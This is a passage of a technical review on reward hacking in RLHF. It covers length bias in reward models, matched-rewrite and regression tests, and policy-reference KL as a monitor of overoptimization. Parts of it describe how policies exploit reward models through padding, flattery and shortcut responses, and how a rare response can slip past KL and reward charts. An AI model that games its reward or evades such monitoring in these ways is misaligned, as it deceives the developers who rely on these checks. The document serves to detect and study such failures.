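| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Models A and B give identical scores to the original answers, and the correlation between length and score is 1 for both, so more answers of this kind would not distinguish them. Padding the answers does, because the matched-pair effect is zero for A and 0.5 for B. A policy trained against B can therefore gain reward by writing longer answers, without finding the additional facts it would need to gain reward from A.

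Real reward models presumably do some of each. If the score is $aq + b\ell$, where $q$ is useful content and $\ell$ is length, then a line fitted to score against length has the slope

$$b + a\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

and only $b$ is a reward for length. In the example the slope is 0.01 per token for both models, but it comes entirely from the second term for A and entirely from the first for B. Comparing answers to the same prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did, removes differences between questions. It leaves this problem in place, since the longer of two answers to one question is often the fuller one.

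Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the error in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because the length of a film review should hardly affect how positive it is. They then resampled the reviews so that more and more of the long ones were positive. The estimated effect of length grew when they subtracted the average score of short reviews from that of long ones, but stayed near zero when they compared matched rewrites.

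The simple comparison also gave much larger length effects than matched rewrites did on open reward models of the time. Reber and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that simple comparisons overstate length bias. They also suggest that the bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, but their evidence doesn't establish this, and later tests with the same kind of rewrite still find a preference for longer answers.

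### Ways to lengthen an answer, and what else they change

The simplest way to lengthen an answer without changing its content is to append a fixed string. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of good and bad answers from a reward-model benchmark in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, one of which appends "and true is true" five times. It altered both answers in each pair to test whether the ranking changed, whereas a developer measuring the effect of length would pad only one. Such padding adds no information and is exactly reproducible. But policies rarely write like that, and a reward model may give the padded answer a low score because it is strange. A fall in score after template padding therefore doesn't show that the reward model would also penalize fluent padding.

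The same experiments show how much scores change when nothing important does. On ordinary chat, one conventionally trained reward model ranked 93.6% of pairs correctly before the alterations and 78.3% after them, and paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the overall drop in accuracy. A length test therefore needs a control group of paraphrases that keep the original length, and the effect of lengthening has to be distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing.

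A language model told to make an answer longer and change nothing else can write far more natural padding, but it will change other things too. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

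Even when there are no typos to correct, rewriting an answer may raise or lower its reward by making it sound like the rewriter. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical a text was of one language model than of others, and correlated this with the text's reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) addresses this problem by rewriting twice. A language model lengthens a short answer and then shortens the result. RATE compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original. In the vowel example, the review rewritten back to begin with a vowel also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect became zero.

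If the score is $f(\text{length, topic}) + g(\text{style})$, then the lengthened version's score minus the original's is the length effect plus $g(\text{rewriter's style}) - g(\text{original style})$. The twice-rewritten version also has the rewriter's style, so comparing the lengthened version with it instead cancels the style terms on average. This holds only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and the reward for style does not depend on length.

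The correction can be large. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen length examples from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One answer, about solid-state drives, scored 0.134 as written, 0.174 after lengthening and 0.163 after shortening again. Of the gain of 0.040, then, about 0.029 survived when the answer was short again, and only 0.010 is left for length. Over all eight examples, comparing each original with its rewrite puts the longer version ahead every time, by 0.019 on average. Comparing the two rewrites puts it ahead five times out of eight, by 0.002. (Eight pairs can't show that ArmoRM is indifferent to length. With this much spread, it would take more than fifty to distinguish an effect of 0.002 from zero.)

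Double rewriting does not solve the problem of added content. A language model tends to add an example or explanation when it lengthens an answer and to remove something when it shortens one. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the style they share, but both content changes widen the difference between them. In the solid-state drive answer, the rewriter expanded a terse note on size into a full sentence. The method therefore measures the reward for length together with the reward for whatever else this rewriter adds when it lengthens an answer.

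### Asking people about the same pairs

A positive effect is a fault only if people wouldn't have wanted the longer version, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested content-matched pairs on both human judges and reward models. GPT-4o made the pairs by double rewriting, varying five traits (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) with 100 queries for each. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided. All four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the public Skywork preference data.

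On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. A shared spurious feature would produce this pattern. The result is also evidence against biased labels as the explanation, but only indirectly, because the people who judged these pairs were not the ones who had labelled the training data.

The individual judgements on length were unreliable. Agreement averaged 71.9% (counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds), about what three people guessing at random would produce. The overall rate is more reliable, because guessing would not have put the shorter version ahead in two thirds of the pairs. With 89 usable pairs, the sampling error on either rate is about ten points each way, well below the gap of 26 points.

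The share of pairs in which the longer version scores higher also differs from the average effect, $\hat\tau$. If a reward model scored the longer version 0.01 higher in six pairs out of ten and 1 point lower in the rest, it would favour length in most pairs, but $\hat\tau$ would be about −0.4. The average is the better guide to the pressure that training puts on typical answers, but the largest positive differences are worth examining separately, because a policy can learn to produce the kinds of answer whose scores padding raises most.

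### Regression on the length difference

Sometimes matched pairs are hard to make, or a developer is studying another trait and only wants length out of the way. A regression can then stand in for rewriting. For each pair of candidate responses, record which one scored higher and how many tokens longer the first is than the second, and fit

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$$

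where $P$ is the probability that the first candidate scores higher. The intercept $\gamma_0$ gives the preference, in log-odds, between candidates of equal length. The slope $\gamma_1$ gives the change for each extra token.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used this approach in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a study of social bias. One of their tests compared a stereotyped sentence that followed from its context with an irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for longer text could have looked like sensitivity to context. For one Skywork reward model, the log-odds in favour of the irrelevant sentence were −1.90, meaning that the irrelevant sentence scored higher in 13% of pairs. After adjustment to equal length, the log-odds were −1.92. The adjustment never exceeded 0.11 for any of the five reward models.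 As a second check, they substituted irrelevant sentences of matching length, and every preference kept its direction, so length did not explain the preferences.

Another result in the study is more troubling for anyone who relies on balanced benchmarks, because the balance hid a preference for length. When the five reward models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations, they all tended to score the longer description higher. The slopes were between 0.07 and 0.14 per token, so ten extra tokens multiply the odds of being picked by between two and four. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of the raw accuracy, because the two descriptions averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words. A policy's answers need not stay balanced in length during training, so the preference could have a larger effect there.

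The slope can be confounded, just as a correlation can, because longer descriptions may also contain more pleasant content. Estimating the intercept requires pairs of nearly equal length. Otherwise, it is extrapolated from pairs whose lengths differ widely. In tests that swapped one pronoun for another, the swap always changed length by the same amount, so no regression could separate the effect of length from that of gender.

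Both methods also depend on how the developer presents the pairs to the reward model. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, one reward model's log-odds went from 0.23 to −1.93, a far bigger shift than any length adjustment produced. The developer should therefore format the pairs exactly as in training. Changing only the batch size also reversed up to 4.3% of the stereotype comparisons and between 2% and 20% of the pronoun comparisons. Scoring the whole set twice shows how small an effect the test can detect.

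### What the tests find in recent reward models

A test of this kind revealed that several recent reward models give low scores to verbose mathematics. For each of a set of school-level problems, Fein and colleagues generated a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

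| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually scored a correct answer higher once it was long. The developers of the other four models had curated their training data to discourage verbosity, and they seem to have gone too far. Some of these four models' losses may instead come from mistakes added during rewriting, which would rightly lower the score. The rewriter was instructed to add explanation and context, and Fein and colleagues describe checking correctness before that expansion.

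Reber and colleagues tested a reward model whose developers had set out to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. Matched rewrites showed a smaller improvement on length than the simple comparison had, and they suggested that the new model might penalise complex answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried their own repair, fine-tuning the reward models on comparisons in which a good answer beats a lengthened version of a bad one. The share of pairs in which the longer version scored higher fell by 15 points (95% interval 1 to 30). Disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3 points, with an interval from a fall of 18 to a rise of 11. So the repair reduced the preference for length, but there is no good evidence that it brought the scores closer to human judgments. Part of the reason may be that the two answers in each added comparison differ in quality as well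 as length, so a reward model can fit the comparisons by giving a lower score to every long answer, useful or not.

Results for the other traits differ a good deal:

- *Formatting.* The same reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. In the training data, a list had beaten an answer without one 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning against lists lowered the preference and, if anything, increased disagreement with people.
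- *Jargon.* The version with more technical language scored higher in 47.5% of pairs, which looks neutral until one sees that people preferred it in only 20.9%.
- *Confidence.* Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cost the five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. They also favoured a wrong answer stated flatly over the same answer with a hedge.
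- *Agreement.* On questions that each reward model otherwise got right, a user's wrong suggestion led it to score the wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did. A pleasant tone and assent to an error are different traits, and one needs separate pairs for each.

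Most of the evidence on whether the length effect is linear concerns whether a single direction in a reward model's internal activations carries it, which is the less relevant sense of "linear" here. Fein and colleagues found that removing one such direction restored most of the lost accuracy on verbose answers for the larger Qwen model (71.0% to 81.4%), but little for the Skywork Llama model (67.7% to 69.8%). The bias is thus roughly linear inside some reward models and less so in others.

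That doesn't tell us whether each additional token earns the same reward. The Skywork Llama model scored mathematical answers lower when they were nearly three times as long, but its scores across a mixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Either the reward rises with length up to some point and then falls, or the effect of length depends on the kind of question, or the longer answers in the benchmark were better. Testing each kind of prompt with pairs in which one answer is 25%, 50%, 100% or 200% longer than the other would help distinguish these explanations. A straight line fitted to the scores could have a slope of zero even if the reward rises and then falls with length.

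### When matched pairs mislead

The most common failure is a pair whose two versions differ in content. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a sentence saying that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, so a reward model that scores it higher may be rewarding the added advice rather than the length. Before scoring, someone should list the claims in both versions for a sample of pairs and discard the pairs whose lists differ. Reading the sample also catches other errors. Reber and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rephrase.

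Deleting repetition from a long answer is often safer than adding words to a short one, because a deletion cannot introduce new facts and the checker only has to confirm that nothing useful was removed. Very terse answers, such as "Paris", are poor material because they cannot be made three times as long without adding content.

Readers may prefer the longer version even when the contents match. A restatement in plainer words adds no facts but can help a beginner, and the human majority chose the longer answer in a third of the pairs above. Zero is therefore the wrong target for $\hat\tau$ wherever users value the extra words. The reward model should instead be compared with people like the intended users judging the same pairs. If they prefer the longer version about as often as the reward model scores it higher, correcting for length would remove something they wanted.

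The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when the pairs are sound but unlike what the policy now writes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which gave lower scores to verbose mathematics, was also the reward model in the GRPO run that doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. A developer who had tested it only on mathematical pairs would have expected shorter answers. The run used prompts from real users, and by the end the policy was writing answers longer than those covered by pairs of 171 and 477 words. A fixed set of responses, however well made, cannot show that a reward model is safe to train against, because the policy will go on to produce different ones.

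The remedy is to build the pairs from the policy's own outputs at several checkpoints. This means sampling answers to a fixed set of prompts at the start of the run and at intervals after it, then rewriting each answer twice in both directions. The report for each checkpoint should give the average change in reward from lengthening answers that are short for their prompt and, separately, from shortening those that are long. Reber and colleagues found that such averages can differ substantially. The gain from lengthening indicates whether the policy still has an incentive to write more, and the loss from shortening indicates how strongly the reward discourages it from cutting long answers. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 in 2024 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

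If the effect of lengthening is clearly positive for the reference policy and shrinks as answers grow, the reward model was rewarding length from the beginning, and growth should slow on its own. If the effect starts near zero and becomes positive only at later checkpoints, the reward model is probably misjudging answers longer than those in its training data, and it needs comparisons at those lengths. If the effect stays near zero while answers keep growing, length itself isn't raising the reward. The added content may deserve its score, another trait may be growing along with length, or the loss may be lengthening answers independently of the reward model.

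## KL drift: what distance from the reference policy shows

A length test can find only exploitation through length, whereas policy-reference KL responds to any change in what the policy writes, including padding, flattery and repetition of a rare token. Developers usually compute this KL already for the KL penalty. But improvement also moves the policy away from the reference. If the reference policy gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the KL on that question is at least log 20, or 3.0 nats. The same minimum applies if the answer is instead a worthless one that the reward model scores too highly.

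### KL per answer and KL per token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the log-ratio between the two policies is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Averaging this sum over responses sampled from the policy gives the KL per sequence. Dividing a batch's total by its number of tokens gives the KL per token. A chart labelled "KL" could show either, and for long answers they differ by a factor of several hundred.

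Sequence KL increases with answer length, even at a constant KL per token. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a sequence KL of 10 nats, and a 400-token answer has 20. In the WebGPT run of Singhal and colleagues, answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, so sequence KL would have more than doubled even if the policy had diverged no further at any position.

The per-token figure can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the policy adds 200 tokens of filler to a 200-token answer, and the filler is so predictable that it contributes only 0.01 nats per token. Sequence KL rises from 10 to 12 nats, while KL per token falls from 0.05 to 0.03. A developer needs both figures and the average length.

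### Three estimators, and what a batch can miss

The exact KL is a sum over every response the policy could write, which nobody can compute, so developers estimate it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. For a token or response sampled from the policy, let $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Then

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r$$

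The average of $k_1$ is the KL by definition, so $k_1$ is unbiased. But its individual values are often negative, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though the KL is never negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but it is biased. $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$. Since $r$ averages 1 under the policy, the added term averages zero and $k_3$ is unbiased. It is also never negative, because $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

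Schulman tried them on two pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation relative to the true KL.

| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are close, estimating the KL to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. When they are further apart, $k_3$ loses most of that advantage.

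$k_3$ is a less obvious choice than its results on normal distributions suggest. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the variance of $k_3$ can be unbounded, because $r$ is enormous for responses that the reference policy would write but the trained policy almost never does.

A policy that has learned to write longer answers could easily produce this situation. Suppose that at some position the reference policy ends the answer with probability 2%, while the trained policy almost never ends it there and keeps all other tokens in their old proportions. The true KL at that position is $-\log 0.98$, or 0.0202 nats. Nearly every sampled token gives $k_1=0.0202$, which is correct, and $k_3=0.0002$, which is about a hundred times too low. $k_2$ is similarly low. The rest of $k_3$'s expected value comes from the very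 rare samples where the policy does stop, and a batch may contain none.

Averaging $k_1$ and $k_3$ over the same large sample is therefore a useful check. If $k_1$ stays clearly higher, the policy has probably stopped producing some text that the reference policy would write. The check requires fresh samples because $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy whose probabilities go into it, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. Samples from an older checkpoint, or from generation software that computes slightly different probabilities, can also create a gap between the two averages.

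Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. At each position of a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions by summing over the whole vocabulary. The estimator is unbiased, and its variance never exceeds that of $k_1$. It would also detect the missing end-of-answer token, because the sum includes every token whether or not the policy sampled it.

An estimator that measures KL well may not work well as a penalty. *KDRL* (2025) explains that $k_3$ is an unbiased estimator of KL but has a biased gradient, while $k_2$ is biased but has an unbiased gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that popular implementations of GRPO put $k_3$ directly into the loss. Two runs with the same KL coefficient may therefore restrain their policies differently if their software uses different estimators.

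### The gold-reward curve

The best evidence on how KL relates to quality comes from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. With $d$ as the square root of the KL per sequence, the gold reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The two coefficients come from fitting the curve, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. As the proxy got larger, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stayed almost unchanged and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly. The form is empirical, and Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

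To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d=\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}}-1$$

If $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.4$, values chosen for illustration, then $\log d=1.5$, so $d$ is about 4.5 and the KL is about 20 nats. The next table varies $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and keeps $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ at 1.

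| $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

At a KL of 50 nats, the policy in the first row would have lost nearly all its gain in gold reward, while the policy in the last row would not yet have reached its peak. Modest differences between reward models produce very large differences in KL because the ratio $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$ appears in an exponent.

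The curve is also flat near its top. For any values of the coefficients, stopping at half the peak KL keeps 95% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice the peak KL keeps 92%. A developer who can roughly locate the peak can therefore stop somewhat early and lose little of the gain.

Finding the peak in true quality requires a trusted measure of quality, because neither the KL nor the proxy reward starts to fall there. In these experiments, proxy reward eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to noise selection, and the downward bend in true quality mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. In principle, a gap between proxy reward and true quality that grows in proportion to $d$ from the start points to a different cause than one that opens late, but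 a developer can tell them apart only with human scores from several checkpoints.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the curve of gold reward against KL. Gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from the reference, and a stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. The penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL with no measurable gain in gold reward, so more of their proxy reward was illusory. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If the result holds, then when a stronger penalty improves the final answers, we can infer that the run had gone too far, but not which error it was exploiting.

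### Whether accelerating KL is a warning

Without a penalty, KL normally curves upwards during training, so the curve alone doesn't show that a run is getting out of control. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ rises by 0.01 per step, the KL after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps is 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats. The fourth hundred steps add seven times as much KL as the first hundred, although the policy has been moving at a constant rate as measured by $d$.

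Schulman's post contains a likely reason. For small changes, KL is approximately quadratic in the parameter change. If successive updates push the parameters in a consistent direction, their distance from the starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL grows in proportion to the square of that number. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, as in a random walk, the KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

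The square root of KL, $d$, is therefore the quantity to plot. It should rise in a nearly straight line without a KL penalty and level off with one. An upward bend means that the policy is moving away from the reference faster, but this can have causes other than exploitation, such as learning-rate warmup or longer answers (doubling the length at constant KL per token multiplies $d$ by 1.4). Plotting the square root of the per-token KL against the accumulated learning rate removes most of both effects.

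There is little evidence that such bends come before a collapse in quality. Gao and colleagues did not test this. In the closest experiment, Çağatan and Akgün (2025, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Some runs used the ordinary KL penalty. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable without comparing it to the reference policy.

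With the entropy bonus, KL grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models without immediate collapse, while similar amounts of KL in the 2.8B model accompanied severe overoptimization. The KL between successive updates also doesn't cleanly separate good runs from bad ones. It kept rising in all the entropy-bonus runs, including some that looked healthy early on, and stayed bounded in KL-penalised runs, including some with a weak penalty that later overoptimized. An alarm on update size would therefore have produced both false alarms and missed failures. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference between model sizes. The entropy bonus also directly rewards the policy for writing improbable text, so some of the drift may have had nothing to do with the reward model.

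In a second case, KL fell while training went wrong. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* trained with rubric rewards over several rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy.

In this 2026 paper, the KL at the end of each round fell from 0.310 to 0.066 over successive rounds, but after the second round the policy's scores on outside tests were falling while its reward kept rising. In a further round, one very large update moved the policy far from the reference and learning stopped. The penalty then brought the KL down from 0.74 to 0.055, the lowest final value of any round, but the policy remained useless. Polarisation and entropy gave earlier warnings. The scores became sharply more polarised one round before performance collapsed, and in the last round the policy's entropy crashed at step 4, before the large update at step 20. This is a single case without a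 learned reward model, so it is better evidence against relying on KL than for relying on polarisation.

### False alarms and misses

KL can rise a lot for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a particular greeting, and the trained policy opens all of them with it. This adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the KL per answer, even if the greeting affects neither the reward model's score nor readers' opinion of the answer. Gao and colleagues note that, in general, a policy can change in ways that affect neither proxy nor gold reward.

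Sudden spikes in KL are just as ambiguous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four causes: reward exploitation, a learning rate that is too high, collapse onto a single response template, and one batch with extreme values. A mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can also cause spikes.

Misses are more worrying, because a small and well-aimed change can alter behaviour at almost no cost in KL. Take one response to a prompt and raise its probability from one in a million to 1%, scaling everything else down to make room. The KL is

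$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.092-0.010=0.082$$

or about 0.08 nats. On a chart where ordinary drift comes to 10 or 20 nats, nobody would notice it, yet the policy now gives that response ten thousand times as often.

This can happen without an extreme reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the closed-form optimum gives the response a probability of 1% once its reward is about 0.92 above that of the alternatives. The average reward would rise by less than 0.01, so the change would not be visible on the reward chart either. A 1% rate hardly matters if the response is merely poor, but it is far too high if the response is dangerous. Sampling a thousand answers to the prompt and counting near-duplicates would find about ten copies.

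A policy can also collapse while its KL stays modest. The penalty uses reverse KL, the divergence of the policy from the reference, which is high when the policy writes responses that the reference would not. It is much less sensitive to good answers that the policy has stopped writing. *ARMOR* (2026) describes policies that narrow onto a few "shortcut" responses without a high penalty, because the reference policy already produced those responses some of the time.

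If the reference policy gives a stock evasion 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it all but one time in a million, the reverse KL is only about log 10, or 2.3 nats. The forward KL, which averages $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\log\pi$ over responses from the reference policy, is about 12 nats if the other responses keep their relative proportions. Measuring the forward KL takes little compute, because a developer can sample a set of answers from the reference policy once and compute their probabilities under each checkpoint. If the forward KL climbs while the reverse KL stays flat, the policy is losing variety, though the answers it loses could be bad as well as good.

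### When rare responses carry the reward

Raising the response's probability to 1% improved the average reward very little because the response's reward was ordinary. If its score were 100 points too high, the same KL divergence of 0.08 nats would raise the average by one point. Kwa and colleagues worked out mathematically which reward distributions allow such large increases in average reward at a small KL divergence.

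"Catastrophic Goodhart" calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Its first theorem states that if rewards under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, another distribution exists with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs this distribution by raising the total probability of all outcomes above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Because each of those outcomes is worth at least $t$, the average rises by roughly $c$ or more.

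The table gives this calculation for $c=1$ with a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, and a light-tailed one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 1 with the light tail and somewhat more with the heavy one. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this gain with less and less KL by relying on rarer and more extreme outcomes. The KL needed with the light tail never approaches zero, because extreme outcomes are too improbable under the reference policy. The second theorem shows that, for light-tailed distributions in general, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as KL does.

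The third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. If the true reward is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, then under any KL limit, however tight, there are policies with an enormous proxy reward whose true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The theorem doesn't show that training would find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and reward would grow together.

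Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem is reassuring. If true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient goes to zero. This result depends heavily on independence. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have noisy scores. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with lucky errors, however strict the selection.

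They found that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed. They based this on both models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and on the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. One plot, for the larger model (Starling 7B-alpha) on random tokens, was ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. Producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Choosing higher-scoring ordinary answers raises reward far more per nat. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

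The same plots are easy to make for any reward model from the policy's own answers, without labels. They are unnecessary if the training code limits rewards to a fixed range, as in the GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail.

### Why no KL threshold transfers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 3 to 10 as a healthy range of KL during training. There is no harm in using this range as a cue to look at the answers, but it depends on too many things to carry over from one project to another.

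Total KL depends on answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, answers of 60 to 200 tokens fall within the range of 3 to 10 nats, so a developer who asks for longer answers can push KL above that range without changing the policy's behaviour per token. KL also depends on the choice of reference. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest good checkpoint, as in the *ARMOR* experiment, KL restarts from zero and no longer measures the distance from the original model. Developers can still track that distance by keeping the original model as a second, fixed reference.

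The method of optimisation changes the meaning of KL altogether. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing the best of 60,000 answers comes to only about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize, and the gold-reward curve for best-of-n has a different form, $d(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}d)$. They concluded that KL should not serve to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brought the two methods much closer together, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap and peaked at a higher gold reward.

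Even within one method, model size may or may not affect how much KL a policy tolerates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL, but Çağatan and Akgün's three model sizes tolerated quite different amounts. Retraining the reward model during the run should also move the peak. Under Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, which they did not test, splitting a run into $k$ equal stages with a fresh reward model for each multiplies the KL at the peak by $k^2$. In the illustrative case above, retraining the reward model once, halfway through the run, would move the peak from 20 nats to 80.

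The amount of preference data also limits how much KL is worth using. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add this to the earlier scaling laws. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and the policy may use a KL of at most $K$. The gain in true reward then cannot exceed

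$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, holds because a policy close to the reference cannot concentrate on the best responses. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution is only so far above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further KL cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful KL by only about log 10, or 2.3 nats.

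Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxies, so the evidence is stronger for very slow returns to data than for the square root. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the result may apply more to covering new prompts than to labelling old ones more thoroughly. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently. A developer can therefore use the formula to decide which way to move a KL limit when the data grow, but not where to set it.

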